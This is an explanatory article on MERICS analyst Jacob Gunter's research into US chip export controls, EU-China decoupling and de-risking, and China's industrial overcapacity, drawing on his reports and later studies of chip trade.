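# Jacob Gunter on chip export controls and EU-China technology policy

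## Who is Jacob Gunter, and what did the 2021 decoupling report find?

Jacob Gunter is an economic analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin think tank, where he heads the "Economy and Industry" program. He writes on China's political economy and industrial policy, and on how European companies and governments should respond to them. Much of that work touches on export controls, which are government restrictions on selling sensitive goods abroad, especially American controls on computer chips. Many European companies build their products with American technology and sell a good share of them in China, but they have little say over either country's rules.

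### Career

Gunter studied international business at the University of Denver, then earned a dual master's degree in Sinology and international studies through the Hopkins-Nanjing Center, run jointly by Johns Hopkins University and Nanjing University. According to MERICS's profile page, *Jacob Gunter*, he had ten years of experience in China when he joined the institute, the last four as "Lead Pen", or chief writer, of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China. A profile from ASIFMA, an Asian financial industry association, also titled *Jacob Gunter*, says he started at the Chamber's Beijing office in 2017. He therefore most likely joined MERICS in 2021, and no earlier than mid-January, when he was still on the Chamber's staff. He began as a senior analyst and rose to lead analyst, a title he still held at the end of March 2025. By mid-September 2025, MERICS's staff list, *Expert:innen*,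 listed him as head of program.

His two employers approach China from different positions. The Chamber is a business lobby that 51 companies founded in 2000. By early 2021 it had more than 1,700 members, whose fees fund it. It presses for market access and equal treatment, and tries to stay on good terms with both the Chinese and European authorities. Its great advantage is that companies tell it things they would not say in public. The drawback is that research based on members' experience will tend to record the costs of export controls more fully than any gain in national security, because companies bear the costs directly while the security gain doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

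MERICS has no members to represent. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set it up in 2013 and has been its main funder. The institute addresses European decision-makers and, according to a job advert on the recruitment site Jobijoba, has also offered advice to private companies. That audience rewards analysis that identifies a problem governments can act on. In March 2021 Beijing sanctioned MERICS in retaliation for EU sanctions over human rights in Xinjiang. This made research inside China much harder for its staff and left the institute with less to lose by criticising Beijing.

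### Export controls, de-risking and two kinds of chip

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad, or forbids the sale. Governments usually keep a list of items and a list of buyers. An exporter checks its product and customer against these lists and applies for a licence if either requires one. Officials then approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. Many of the items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the system. It added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to its list of buyers, the Entity List, in 2019.

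American rules also cover many goods that never pass through the United States. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product needs an American licence if controlled US parts make up more than a certain share of its value, usually 25%. At that threshold, a German machine worth €100,000 would need a licence if it contained €30,000 of controlled American chips, but not if it contained €20,000. The Foreign Direct Product Rule can cover goods with no American parts if the maker used American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses these, and in 2020 Washington used the rule to cut Huawei off from chips made in Taiwan.

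Decoupling means cutting economic and technological ties between countries, whether by government action or company choice. De-risking is the EU's more modest policy of reducing dangerous dependencies on China while keeping most trade. "De-risking" entered EU policy in 2023, after Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used it in a speech that MERICS co-hosted in Brussels. A carmaker that buys all its magnets in China de-risks if it finds a second supplier elsewhere, and decouples if it stops buying from China. When Gunter and his co-authors wrote in 2020, only "decoupling" was in common use, and they used it broadly enough to include China's long-standing barriers to foreign companies, which had stopped many ties from forming.

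Engineers sort chips by process node, a label in nanometres for a generation of manufacturing technology. Smaller numbers mean denser, more capable chips. Advanced chips run smartphones, data centres and AI systems. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the type of lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon with light, needed to make the best of them. Mature-node chips, also called legacy chips, come from older processes of roughly 22 nanometres and above and go into cars, machines and appliances. They are cheap and many firms make them, but carmakers cannot finish a car without them. American export controls have mainly targeted advanced chips.

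### How the nine authors worked

The Chamber and MERICS published *Decoupling: Severed Ties and Patchwork Globalisation* on 14 January 2021. Ester Cañada Amela, Tom Groot Haar, Jacob Gunter and Carl Hayward wrote it for the Chamber, and Rebecca Arcesati, Mikko Huotari, John Lee, Caroline Meinhardt and Max J. Zenglein for MERICS. According to ASIFMA, Gunter had a leading role. He presented two of the report's four thematic parts in video interviews, trade with Meinhardt and digital technology with Arcesati and Lee.

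Most of the evidence came from companies. In autumn 2020 (October in the text, September in the tables), the European Chamber (2021) surveyed its members and received 120 responses, from about 7% of the membership. Four further surveys of specialist working groups drew 13 to 30 respondents each, and the authors interviewed dozens of companies. The evidence excludes firms that had already left China or had never entered, and companies worried about decoupling may have been more likely to respond.

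Half of the 120 respondents had already felt a negative effect of decoupling, and 72% expected one. Yet they ranked decoupling last among nine business challenges, behind the global slowdown, the pandemic and rising labour costs. Only 11% rated their preparation as high. The authors divided decoupling into nine "layers" in four groups and asked about most of them separately.

| Group | Layers | Members expecting harm |
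|---|---|---|
| Macro | Politics; finance | 59%; 70% |
| Trade | Supply chains; critical inputs | 68%; 49% |
| Innovation | Research and development; standards | 68% for standards; research became a layer only after the survey |
| Digital | Data governance; network equipment; telecoms services | 76% for data; 85% for the other two together |

Critical inputs, the layer that includes chips, worried the fewest members, and 42% expected no effect from it. The authors still placed it in their most urgent category. They reasoned that every company uses the internet and only some depend on a particular chip, but that the loss could be far worse for those few, since a carmaker without semiconductors has no product, while a bank that cannot move staff data out of China is only inconvenienced.

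### Why tariffs failed and technology restrictions hurt

Donald Trump's first administration began a trade war in 2018, using tariffs to push production out of China, and also waged a technology war through export controls and bans on Chinese suppliers. In *Decoupling*, Cañada Amela, Groot Haar and colleagues concluded that the trade war had largely failed to force firms back to their home countries, while the technology war was doing real damage.

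Tariffs failed because large companies could avoid the border where they applied. Most European multinationals in China produced there for Chinese customers, and many of those interviewed already bought 80 to 90% of their supplies for that market locally. Others changed which plants served which markets. One manufacturer had supplied Japan, South Korea and Taiwan from its Japanese plant and the United States from its Chinese ones. It began supplying the United States from Japan and the Asian markets from China, and so avoided the 25% American tariff. When a company could not avoid a tariff, the cost fell on whoever had no alternative. A firm assembling syringes in China could drop its American supplier or demand a discount, but a maker of MRI scanners, which need very particular parts, had to pay. Smaller companies, with specialised products and few sites, were hurt most.

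Companies cannot get around an export control in this way when a part has only one supplier. American firms held 45% of the world chip market in 2018, against 9% for European firms and 5% for Chinese ones, and one maker of industrial tools told the European Chamber that losing a certain American processor would in effect close its business in China. In the survey of 16 companies in the most exposed industries, 73% imported no more than 15% of their components by value, and 60% imported no more than 15% of their manufacturing equipment. But 27% depended on American chips or software for which they had no alternative, and 20% were in the same position with equipment. The percentages are consistent with 15 answers, in which case the 27% would be four companies and the 20% would be three. That is enough to show that the problem existed, but too few to show how common it was.

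The share of imports by value is a poor guide to the danger, since one missing part can stop a whole production line. In late 2020, carmakers in China ran short of chips for electronic control units, the small computers that run a vehicle's functions. Pandemic disruption and stockpiling by Chinese companies had caused the shortage, and suppliers expected to need six to nine months to catch up. Manufacturers kept making their most profitable models and shut down other lines. The authors saw this accident as a preview of what a deliberate cut-off would do. The comparison is fair as to how a shortage disrupts production, but carmakers mostly lacked mature-node chips, and the authors did not distinguish these from the advanced chips that Washington was trying to keep from Huawei.

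The authors found that few European companies had yet felt a direct effect from the export controls. Most European chipmakers could go on supplying Huawei because their products contained less than 25% American content. In one passage, the authors also wrongly treat that threshold as an exemption from the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which a product with hardly any American content can still need a licence. A few suppliers gained customers as Chinese firms replaced American products with European ones, though those suppliers expected Chinese products to replace theirs in turn.

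Most of the losses companies could already identify were in the digital layers, and Chinese rules caused many of them. European telecoms suppliers had less than 11% of the Chinese market, compared with more than 30% in other countries, according to the EU's ambassador in Beijing. Chinese customers had begun to ask whether foreign products were "autonomous and controllable", an official phrase that in practice favoured domestic products. Certifying a single product took nine to twelve months and required approval from a dozen ministries. Aerospace companies had delayed expanding their research in China because they feared that China's new Export Control Law would stop them taking the results out of the country. Further reports in 2022, 2023 and 2025 covered foreign companies' research in China. The "technology war" in the headline finding therefore included many Chinese measures, some from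 well before 2018.

The 2021 decoupling report found that how a company fared depended on how badly China needed it, and compared the different groups to passengers on a plane. Makers of chip technology, industrial software, chemicals and machinery were in business class, because China could not become self-reliant without them. Carmakers were in economy. They were welcome enough, but they were at the end of the value chain, so losing them would not disable any other industry. Telecoms and digital firms were in the cargo hold.

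### One system or two

Companies that wanted to keep serving both China and the rest of the world had two broad options. With "dual systems", a company runs one supply chain and research operation for China and another for everywhere else. This is a thorough form of siloing, which means separating a company's China business from its global business so that trouble in one does not spread to the other. With "flexible architecture", a company develops a common product from parts that are acceptable everywhere and swaps in separate versions of the sensitive parts.

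The cost of dual systems per unit depends on volume. If a second system costs €100 million, a carmaker that sells a million cars in China over the life of the model adds €100 to the cost of each, while one that sells 50,000 adds €2,000. Chemical producers, which make large quantities of a few products for years at a time, could absorb the cost more easily than carmakers, who told the authors that their research costs would double in some areas. Some smaller European banks doubted that a separate computer system for China could ever pay for itself and thought they might have to leave China.

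Flexible architecture suited cars better in principle. If only the self-driving software has to differ, the manufacturer can make separate versions of it and share the rest. But the saving lasts only until governments change the list of sensitive parts. A modern car may have more than a hundred electronic control units, and each new restriction can force engineers to rework the parts around the restricted one. The report described this option as promising but fragile, and gave no overall cost for either approach.

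### Advice and reception

Cañada Amela and colleagues advised companies to set up a task force at headquarters, work out which present and possible measures could affect them, their suppliers or their customers, and compare the cost of the two systems. Most of the companies interviewed had audited their own supplies, but few had looked at their suppliers' suppliers, where a missing chip could do just as much harm. Stockpiling could give companies some time, but it would cost money.

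The 2021 decoupling report recommended that governments keep restrictions proportionate to the risk and restrict only the dangerous link in a value chain. It called on the EU to jointly review its dependence on critical inputs, set up something like an economic security council, prepare for Chinese retaliation, and speak out against all-out decoupling. Together, these recommendations are close to what Brussels later called de-risking. The report also asked China to narrow its self-reliance drive and stop using export controls as a threat, although it said elsewhere that outsiders could probably do little to change Beijing's course.

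The two institutions emphasized different points when presenting the findings. In its press release, the European Chamber (2021) called on governments to "reverse deglobalisation", and its president, Jörg Wuttke, spoke of finding a way back to closer integration. Mikko Huotari, the director of MERICS, spoke of a fine line between open markets and proportionate responses to security concerns. The report is closer to Huotari's view. It says there was no golden age before Trump to return to, because China had kept large parts of its economy closed all along.

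Chinese state media put the blame on Washington. The Global Times, a newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, covered the launch the same day under the headline *Trump’s decoupling with China hurts Europe’s supply line* (2021). Its analysts told European business to take its complaints to Washington, and one of them, Cui Hongjian of the China Institute of International Studies, called the Chamber's worries about Chinese technology exports and market access baseless. The article did mention China's self-reliance drive and its Export Control Law, and it quoted Wuttke asking both capitals to show restraint. But it omitted the argument that Trump supplied the spark and China the "powder keg". It also presented two figures misleadingly. The 68% of members who expected harm from supply-chain decoupling had answered a question about tariffs and relocation in general, with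 no mention of who was responsible, and the article described the 27% without an alternative to American chips or software as 27% of "European companies".

### What later events bore out

Several of the authors' expectations proved sound. They thought that Joe Biden would keep Trump's tariffs for a time and seek allies in controlling technology, and that controls coordinated with countries such as the Netherlands and Japan would work better than American controls alone. Biden kept the tariffs, and in 2023 both countries restricted their exports of chipmaking equipment. The authors also wrote that the United States might extend its rules through a lower *de minimis* threshold or a broader Foreign Direct Product Rule. Washington broadened the rule in October 2022 and later cut the threshold to zero for some chipmaking machines. The authors also warned that Beijing could exploit Europe's dependence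 on rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which are essential for strong magnets. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven of them, and some European car suppliers had to halt production.

Other expectations also proved wrong. Most of the companies interviewed assumed that the United States would keep targeting individual Chinese firms, but the October 2022 controls applied to advanced chips for China as a whole. The authors believed that governments had begun to rein in the trade war, but in 2025 American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% for a few weeks. The authors also put considerable hope in an investment agreement that the EU and China had concluded in principle in December 2020, which the European Parliament froze the following May in response to the sanctions that had also hit MERICS. It was China's government that deliberately cut European carmakers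 off from chips in October 2025. It blocked exports of simple mature-node chips from the Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government had intervened in the company's management.

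## What do US chip export controls do to China and to European companies?

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales to China of advanced computing chips and the machines that make them. It also required Americans to get a licence before supporting certain chip work there. The Netherlands and Japan added controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. According to Jiang's *China’s semiconductor ambitions dealt fresh blow by new Dutch export rules*, from 1 September that year ASML needed a Dutch licence to sell China its most advanced immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are one generation behind its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) ones. By late 2026 Washington still banned sales of the best American AI chips to China, but it licensed some older models, such as Nvidia's H200. Chinese companies could also rent the banned chips in data centres abroad, which many American lawmakers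 considered a loophole, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent with more computing capacity than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule applies worldwide, including to European data centres, with no *de minimis* exemption. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

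### Three studies of research in China

Gunter's most detailed work on chip companies comes from a project, funded by the German research ministry, on corporate research and development. He wrote its three studies with Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, who heads the science, technology and innovation program at MERICS. The studies of June 2022 and April 2023 drew on surveys and interviews of European Chamber members. The 2023 study, MERICS's *China's innovation system and the localization dilemma*, is named after a problem many members faced. Chinese incentives made it attractive to do more research in China, but doing so raised the risk that knowledge would pass to Chinese competitors. In August 2023 MERICS published a short comment by Gunter and his colleague Antonia Hmaidi, *China faces an uphill climb while the West needs to make unpopular choices*.

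The last study, *The Trade-offs of Innovating in China in Times of Global Technology Rivalry* (Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter, 2025), builds on a two-day conference of companies, industry associations, academics and think-tank researchers in Berlin in December 2024. It gives no sample sizes for the earlier surveys, and most of its figures come from other organisations. In the Chamber's 2024 business survey, 41% of respondents reported some decoupling between their China operations and their headquarters over the previous two years. In a 2024 survey of multinationals by Asia Growth Partners, 61% were investing more in innovation programs in China and 24% were investing less. Both surveys covered many industries, so Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter's conclusions about chip companies in particular rest mainly on interviews and the judgement of conference participants.

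### Courted, then crowded out

The 2021 decoupling report sorted foreign companies into business class, economy class and the cargo hold, according to how badly China needed them. In 2025 Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter explained that a company's class depends on how strategic Beijing considers its technology and how far the company is ahead of its Chinese competitors. A company with a strategic technology and a long lead can expect full ownership of its Chinese subsidiary, easier access to land, subsidies, tax breaks and better support in patent disputes. As its lead shrinks, it loses these favours and falls straight from business class to the cargo hold, because the technology is still strategic once a Chinese firm has mastered it. Carmakers get fewer favours but are less likely to be pushed out, since their factories provide jobs and tax revenue without taking sales from a Chinese firm that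 Beijing wants to build up.

Foreign suppliers can start losing sales before the Chinese product is as good as theirs, because Beijing tilts the market towards a local product once it is "good enough". The reasoning is that sales pay for research, and that large production runs lower costs and let engineers improve a product more often. Moving orders from a foreign supplier to a domestic one therefore helps the domestic supplier close the rest of the gap. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter trace this sequence in high-speed rail, telecoms equipment and electric vehicles, and they see mature-node chips following it too.

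These precedents are from other industries, and the authors name no European chip company that China has already pushed out. For most of the chip industry, the second half of the sequence is still a forecast, and how soon it might come true differs by product. MERICS figures from work not credited to Gunter show China's share of the world memory-chip market rising from 0.6% to 5% in four years. But in processors, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was about five years behind and had no access to ASML's EUV machines. On this evidence, makers of standard memory chips have more reason to worry than ASML does.

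### One company's choices

A hypothetical German company illustrates what European companies could lose under export controls. It makes lasers for chip factories and sells €1 billion worth a year, 30% of it in China. It spends 15% of its revenue, or €150 million, on research.

The laser maker could keep all its production in Germany and export to China. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter found that many European firms with strategic technology prefer this because they fear theft of their know-how and expect further American restrictions. Sometimes they have no choice, because the law lets them export certain chip technology to China but not produce it there. Exporting protects the laser maker's lead, but the company forgoes the subsidies, works further from its customers than local competitors do, and could lose its whole Chinese business if an official refuses a licence.

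If the law allows it, the company could instead localise by moving production, suppliers or research into China. It would gain official favour and access to a dense network of suppliers that lets engineers change a product quickly. Local parts would also keep the factory running if a government blocked shipments from Europe. Some larger companies reason similarly about research, because a subsidiary would keep the know-how it had already received if a government banned further transfers to China, whereas a ban on one component can stop a production line.

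The drawback is that the company cannot take the knowledge back either. European firms train Chinese suppliers to meet global quality standards, which Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter call a neglected form of technology transfer. Suppose one of those suppliers helps a local competitor build a good-enough laser, and the German company loses its Chinese customers and €300 million in revenue. If it still spends the same share of revenue on research, its research budget falls by €45 million a year, just as the competitor starts to sell in other countries.

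Siloing would protect the laser maker against a different danger, that Washington or Beijing cuts the links between its Chinese branch and its headquarters. But running two systems is expensive, and the separation can cause friction inside the company. The European Chamber's 2024 position paper, which Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter quote, describes misunderstandings between headquarters and Chinese branches that slowed existing operations, held up new projects and in some cases led companies to downsize or close. Headquarters that leave their China expertise to local staff may also fail to notice when a decision made in China harms the rest of the company.

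A successful silo creates a problem for European governments too. They long accepted the argument that companies' growth in China would support research and engineering jobs at home. A branch that buys its parts and does its research in China supports far fewer of those jobs. Officials repeatedly asked the two authors what good such a company's success did for European citizens.

### Where the trade went

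In *Throwing sand in the chips* (2026), economists Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined how export controls affect trade as a whole, which interviews with companies cannot show. They used monthly export data from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the EU, Taiwan, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea, covering 32 product categories, from raw materials to finished chips and the machines that make them. They matched the data with four rounds of US controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023, but left out measures against single companies such as Huawei.

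Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in trade affected by a policy with the change in unaffected trade. Suppose a country's exports of a controlled machine to China rise from €100 million to €180 million, while comparable uncontrolled trade grows by 20%. Without the controls, the machine's exports would presumably also have grown by 20%, to €120 million. The estimated effect of the controls is therefore an increase of €60 million, or 50%, over that level.

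| Exports to China | Estimated effect of US controls |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | down 21% |
| Equipment from the United States | no statistically significant change |
| Equipment from the other exporters, on average | up 66.2% |
| Equipment from the EU | up 139% |
| Equipment from Japan | up 65% |

The average increase of 66.2% is worth about $11.45 billion a year, which implies exports of around $17 billion before the controls. The controls of October 2022 raised equipment exports by 28% and those of November 2023 by 74.2%. The increase became clear after about eight months and lasted until the end of the data. Other countries' chip exports rose at first and then fell. Unlike the other exporters, Taiwan sold less of both chips and equipment.

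Bonnet and colleagues conclude that China turned to other suppliers for machines it could not yet make itself, and that Washington's rules had limited force abroad. The evidence for the direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is less certain. China was subsidising new chip factories during the same years, and the method cannot fully separate a Chinese boom in demand for these particular machines from a reaction to American controls. Trade categories are also too broad to distinguish machines for advanced chips from those for mature-node chips, which the controls mostly did not cover. Some of the purchases were probably stockpiling, which may reduce purchases the following year. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers rushed to import equipment before the October 2022 rules took effect, and cites a 64.8% year-on-year rise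 in ASML's sales to China.

### ASML and the MATCH Act

European equipment makers sold more to China while American controls tightened, and some members of Congress want to end that. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, would hold ASML to the same restrictions as its American competitors, under threat of sanctions. According to Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, the bill would in effect ban ASML from selling new chipmaking machines to China, which provides about a fifth of its annual revenue. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML would also have to stop servicing machines already in China, which could make Chinese stockpiles less valuable because the machines need regular maintenance.

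The White House could decide how strictly to apply the law, so ASML might keep some of this business but could not plan on it. Reiners also expects Beijing would make an example of the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China. European companies would then suffer from a policy that their own governments had not chosen. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, expressed serious concerns. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports both statements. The outlet is Chinese state media and has an interest in disputes between Washington and its allies, though the Dutch government has openly opposed the bill.

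### Do the controls hold China back?

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, have warned that controls encourage China to replace American technology. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that the restrictions limited China's access to equipment it needed for the next generation of chips, but that China also invested more in its own industry and bought less from American firms, which need the revenue for research. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and recommends combining narrow restrictions with steady investment in the United States. Bonnet and colleagues cite company-level research finding that Chinese firms dependent on American imports became more innovative after Washington targeted them,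 while their American suppliers became less innovative.

Other analysts blame gaps in the controls. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) called advanced chips China's largest strategic dependency on the United States and its allies. China spent $385 billion on imported chips in 2024, more than it spent on oil, and the best American AI chips were five times better than the best Chinese ones. He argued that Washington should protect this lead by closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, add that the United States needs its partners to do this.

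Both camps can cite the best-known Chinese success, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. The phone, released in September 2023, had a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, although American controls aimed to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometres. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used DUV machines and split each complex pattern into several simpler ones, which it printed one after another. To those who worry about substitution, this shows that controls push Chinese firms to find workarounds. But SMIC needed foreign lithography machines to do it, and a stricter rule might have kept some of them out of China. Both camps can also cite the trade estimates, which show that American controls failed to cut China off from equipment and that other countries kept selling it.

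The disagreement is over whether stricter controls would slow China's chip production or speed it up. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the AI computing capacity installed in the United States with the capacity available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. It estimates that under a lenient policy, the American lead would peak at seven times the Chinese total in 2027, then fall by 2030 to five times if China struggles to expand chip production and to three times if it succeeds. Under strict enforcement, the lead would reach twelve times in 2027, then grow to seventeen times by 2030 if China struggles but fall to five times if it succeeds. Strict enforcement therefore gives the United States a larger lead in either case, but this advantage could disappear by 2030 if enforcement also makes Chinese success much more likely, as the CSIS researchers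 fear.

Gunter's published studies do not take a side on whether American controls work. His work with Groenewegen-Lau does weaken one argument for relaxing them, that continued sales would keep China dependent on foreign suppliers. China displaced foreign makers of trains and telecoms equipment even though they were free to sell there, so a chip company that keeps its access may still lose its customers later. Controls could still speed up that process. For Europe, Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter recommend open markets in less sensitive industries, and industrial policy and possibly specific export controls in strategic ones. They also think governments owe more support to chip companies that protect their technology by staying out of China, since these companies give up revenue in the short term and may later face subsidised Chinese competitors in Europe. They suggest a "grand bargain" in which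 companies get lighter regulation, cheaper energy and targeted aid, and in return give more weight to European interests when deciding what to take to China.

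## How does Gunter explain China's industrial policy, in chips and beyond?

Gunter and his co-authors trace the pressure on European companies to the way the Communist Party runs China's economy. They argue that the party wants China to make whatever foreigners could withhold, and accepts waste and losses to achieve this. Chinese companies then build more factories than demand at home requires and sell the extra output abroad.

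### How the party steers companies

Zenglein and Gunter (2023), in *The Party Knows Best*, argue that under Xi Jinping, who has led the party since 2012, how the party treats a company depends less on who owns it than on how useful it is to the party. Self-reliance is the leadership's first priority. Growth and household incomes still matter, but less than they did under Xi's predecessors. The party uses ownership, punishments and rewards to bring companies into line.

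State firms are the easiest to direct, because one government body, SASAC, owns many of the largest. It can get firms such as the shipping line COSCO and state shipbuilders to work together.

Beijing both punishes and rewards private companies. In November 2020 it suddenly blocked what would have been the largest stock-market listing in history, that of Ant, the financial affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised China's state-dominated banks. State entities also took "golden shares" in two Alibaba units, 1% stakes that carry special voting rights. Beijing did not need to discipline Huawei in this way, because the company already shared the party's aims. State policy banks, which lend in support of government goals, provided tens of billions of dollars to Huawei and its customers for projects abroad.

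Beijing bargains with foreign companies over access to the Chinese market. It made foreign makers of high-speed trains form joint ventures and hand over technology. But it let the German chemical company BASF own all of a $10 billion plant in Guangdong, because China would otherwise have had to import the advanced chemicals made there.

The party also steers finance through state banks, which offer cheap loans, and government "guidance funds", which buy shares in favoured companies. In a case study for *The Party Knows Best*, Alexander Brown of MERICS describes Leaderdrive, a small maker of robot parts in which a state-backed fund held 5%. Subsidies rose from 3% of its revenue in 2017 and 2018 to 6% from 2019 to 2022, after it joined a government program for promising small firms.

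Most of these examples are famous companies or official favourites, and Zenglein and Gunter acknowledge that most private firms escape close control. They are less convincing when they argue that China's productivity has stagnated because so much innovation went into replacing goods it could have imported. Their productivity data end in 2019, before Xi's 2020 call for a nationwide effort to close technology gaps.

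### From subsidies to exports

*Beyond Overcapacity* (2025), which Gunter wrote with Brown, François Chimits, Antonia Hmaidi, Abigaël Vasselier and Max Zenglein, describes how this system affects markets. Overcapacity, meaning production capacity well beyond what can be sold at a profit, happens in every economy. Normally, falling prices drive the weakest companies out of business and the surplus disappears. The paper argues that in China the state interrupts this correction.

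The process starts with central and local governments offering subsidies, cheap land and cheap loans to industries that Beijing favours. Banks have plenty to lend, since China's savings rate is 34%, compared with 24% in middle- and high-income countries. Private investors follow the official signals, partly because the property crash and the crackdown on internet companies have left them few alternatives. According to Gunter and colleagues, investment in manufacturing grew at double-digit rates year after year.

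Consumption did not keep up, because Beijing supports producers far more than households. Household spending was 38.5% of GDP in 2021, while around 60% is typical of rich countries. The resulting gap is visible in the car industry, where the trade association forecast sales of 26.8 million passenger cars for 2024 but manufacturers' targets added up to around 30 million. The manufacturers could not all meet their targets, so they cut prices.

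A hypothetical carmaker shows why a price war leads to exports. Its plant can build 80,000 cars a year and costs 1 billion yuan to run, however many it builds. Parts and labour add 80,000 yuan per car. The company breaks even if it sells 50,000 cars at 100,000 yuan each. If a price war cuts the price to 90,000 yuan, it loses 500 million. Exporting another 30,000 cars at the lower price would reduce the loss to 200 million, so the exports make sense for the company even though the price does not cover the full cost of a car.

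In most countries such a company would eventually run out of credit. In China the local government wants to keep the jobs and hopes its own carmaker will outlast the others, so it helps with loans and subsidies. *China's overcapacity and the EU*, a 2025 briefing by Goreichy, Gunter and Stec, reports that nearly a quarter of Chinese industrial firms were making losses. Steel shows the effect on export prices. In the first three quarters of 2024, China exported 21% more steel by volume but earned 5% less for it, so the average price fell by about a fifth. Cheaper raw materials may explain part of that fall.

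To predict where this will happen next, Gunter and colleagues looked for features shared by steel, cars, mature-node chips and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). They then searched for the same features elsewhere.

| When overcapacity is likely | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Short term | Mature-node chips; low- to mid-range machinery and components; IT equipment; low- to mid-range medical devices; pharmaceuticals |
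| Medium to long term | Electrolysers; advanced medical devices; advanced machinery and components; new materials |

The list covers much of Europe's core industry, but it rests on MERICS's unpublished projections. The authors also chose four industries in which they already suspected a problem, so they cannot say how often industries with the same features avoid such a problem. Electrolysers are a doubtful case because Chinese factories used only 14% of their capacity in 2023, but American and European factories used about as small a share of theirs.

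### Tariffs, quotas and local suppliers

Gunter and colleagues want the EU to act first where subsidised Chinese goods undercut strong European industries, as with electric cars and chemicals, or where Europe could lose production it needs for its security, as with steel. They would leave most imports from China, including most consumer goods, for later, because these threaten no European industry and pose little security risk.

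The EU has two main legal tools for this. Anti-dumping duties are tariffs on goods that a company sells abroad for less than at home, and countervailing duties are tariffs that offset subsidies. If the hypothetical carmaker receives subsidies worth 9,000 yuan per car, a 10% duty on the export price of 90,000 yuan cancels them out. The EU already imposes countervailing duties on Chinese electric cars. But these duties can offset only the subsidies that investigators can document, and they do not help a European carmaker competing with the same Chinese car in Brazil.

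A Chinese company can also avoid the duty by assembling its cars in Europe from Chinese parts, so the authors suggest allowing such investments only if the company uses local suppliers. For steel, they recommend duties, quotas and public money to rebuild the industry. For electrolysers, they propose reserving a minority of European demand for local production, so that buyers still benefit from cheap Chinese machines. They would also restrict Chinese participation in some EU research programs. The authors would prefer the EU to do all this with partners, but they advise it to start alone because a perfect coalition could take too long. They do not estimate what their measures would cost European buyers.

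Brussels has moved in this direction. In June 2026 the news site Semafor reported that the EU was preparing a package of protective measures. A proposed Industrial Accelerator Act would add "Made in EU" sourcing requirements and stricter reviews of foreign investment. Beijing threatened to retaliate.

### What has changed since April 2025

In *Shockwaves Made in China*, published in October 2025, Gunter and Huotari (2025) gave the Chinese model a blunter name, "brute-force development". They also described a "price vortex", in which a European company that has to match Chinese prices that do not cover costs keeps its sales but loses the profit it needs for investment. During the first "China shock", after 2001, cheap imports hurt American factories while Europe sold China the machines, cars and chemicals it needed to grow. China now competes in those industries.

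Gunter and Huotari see three options for Europe. It could stay open and trust its companies to adapt, but it might lose whole industries before they do. It could shield its market, which would invite retaliation, including over rare earths. Or it could protect some sectors and compete harder elsewhere, which might end in half-measures. They want European subsidies to be evidence-based, transparent and time-limited, but they do not explain how to reconcile this with their warning that carefully calibrated measures would come too late.

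In early 2026 Gunter and Esther Goreichy, a visiting fellow at MERICS, launched a set of regularly updated charts and presented them in a MERICS podcast, *China's overcapacities, with Jacob Gunter and Esther Goreichy*. Their accompanying MERICS comment, *China's overcapacity threatens to reshuffle global industrial bases*, reports that 24% of industrial firms made a loss in 2025 and puts China's trade surplus at a record $1.2 trillion. About 30% of medium- and long-term loans went to industrial firms in 2024, twice the share of the previous decade. The comment also links Chinese exports to the loss of up to 500 EU manufacturing jobs a day, but does not separate China's role from other causes, such as energy prices.

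By then Beijing had its own campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for ruinous competition. The government set minimum prices for solar products and pushed electric carmakers to merge. Goreichy and Gunter expected the campaign to achieve little, because it did nothing to raise household spending and local governments kept protecting their companies.

One part of the mechanism has since weakened. In December 2025, MERICS's *Overcapacities Dashboard*, an earlier version of the charts, showed investment growing much faster in manufacturing than in other sectors, despite a sharp slowdown. By October 2026, MERICS's *China Overcapacities Monitor* showed manufacturing investment falling, although favoured industries were still attracting more money. MERICS blames the weak economy and the debts of local governments, which now have less to spend on companies. The model may therefore be running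 short of money, even if Beijing still supports it.

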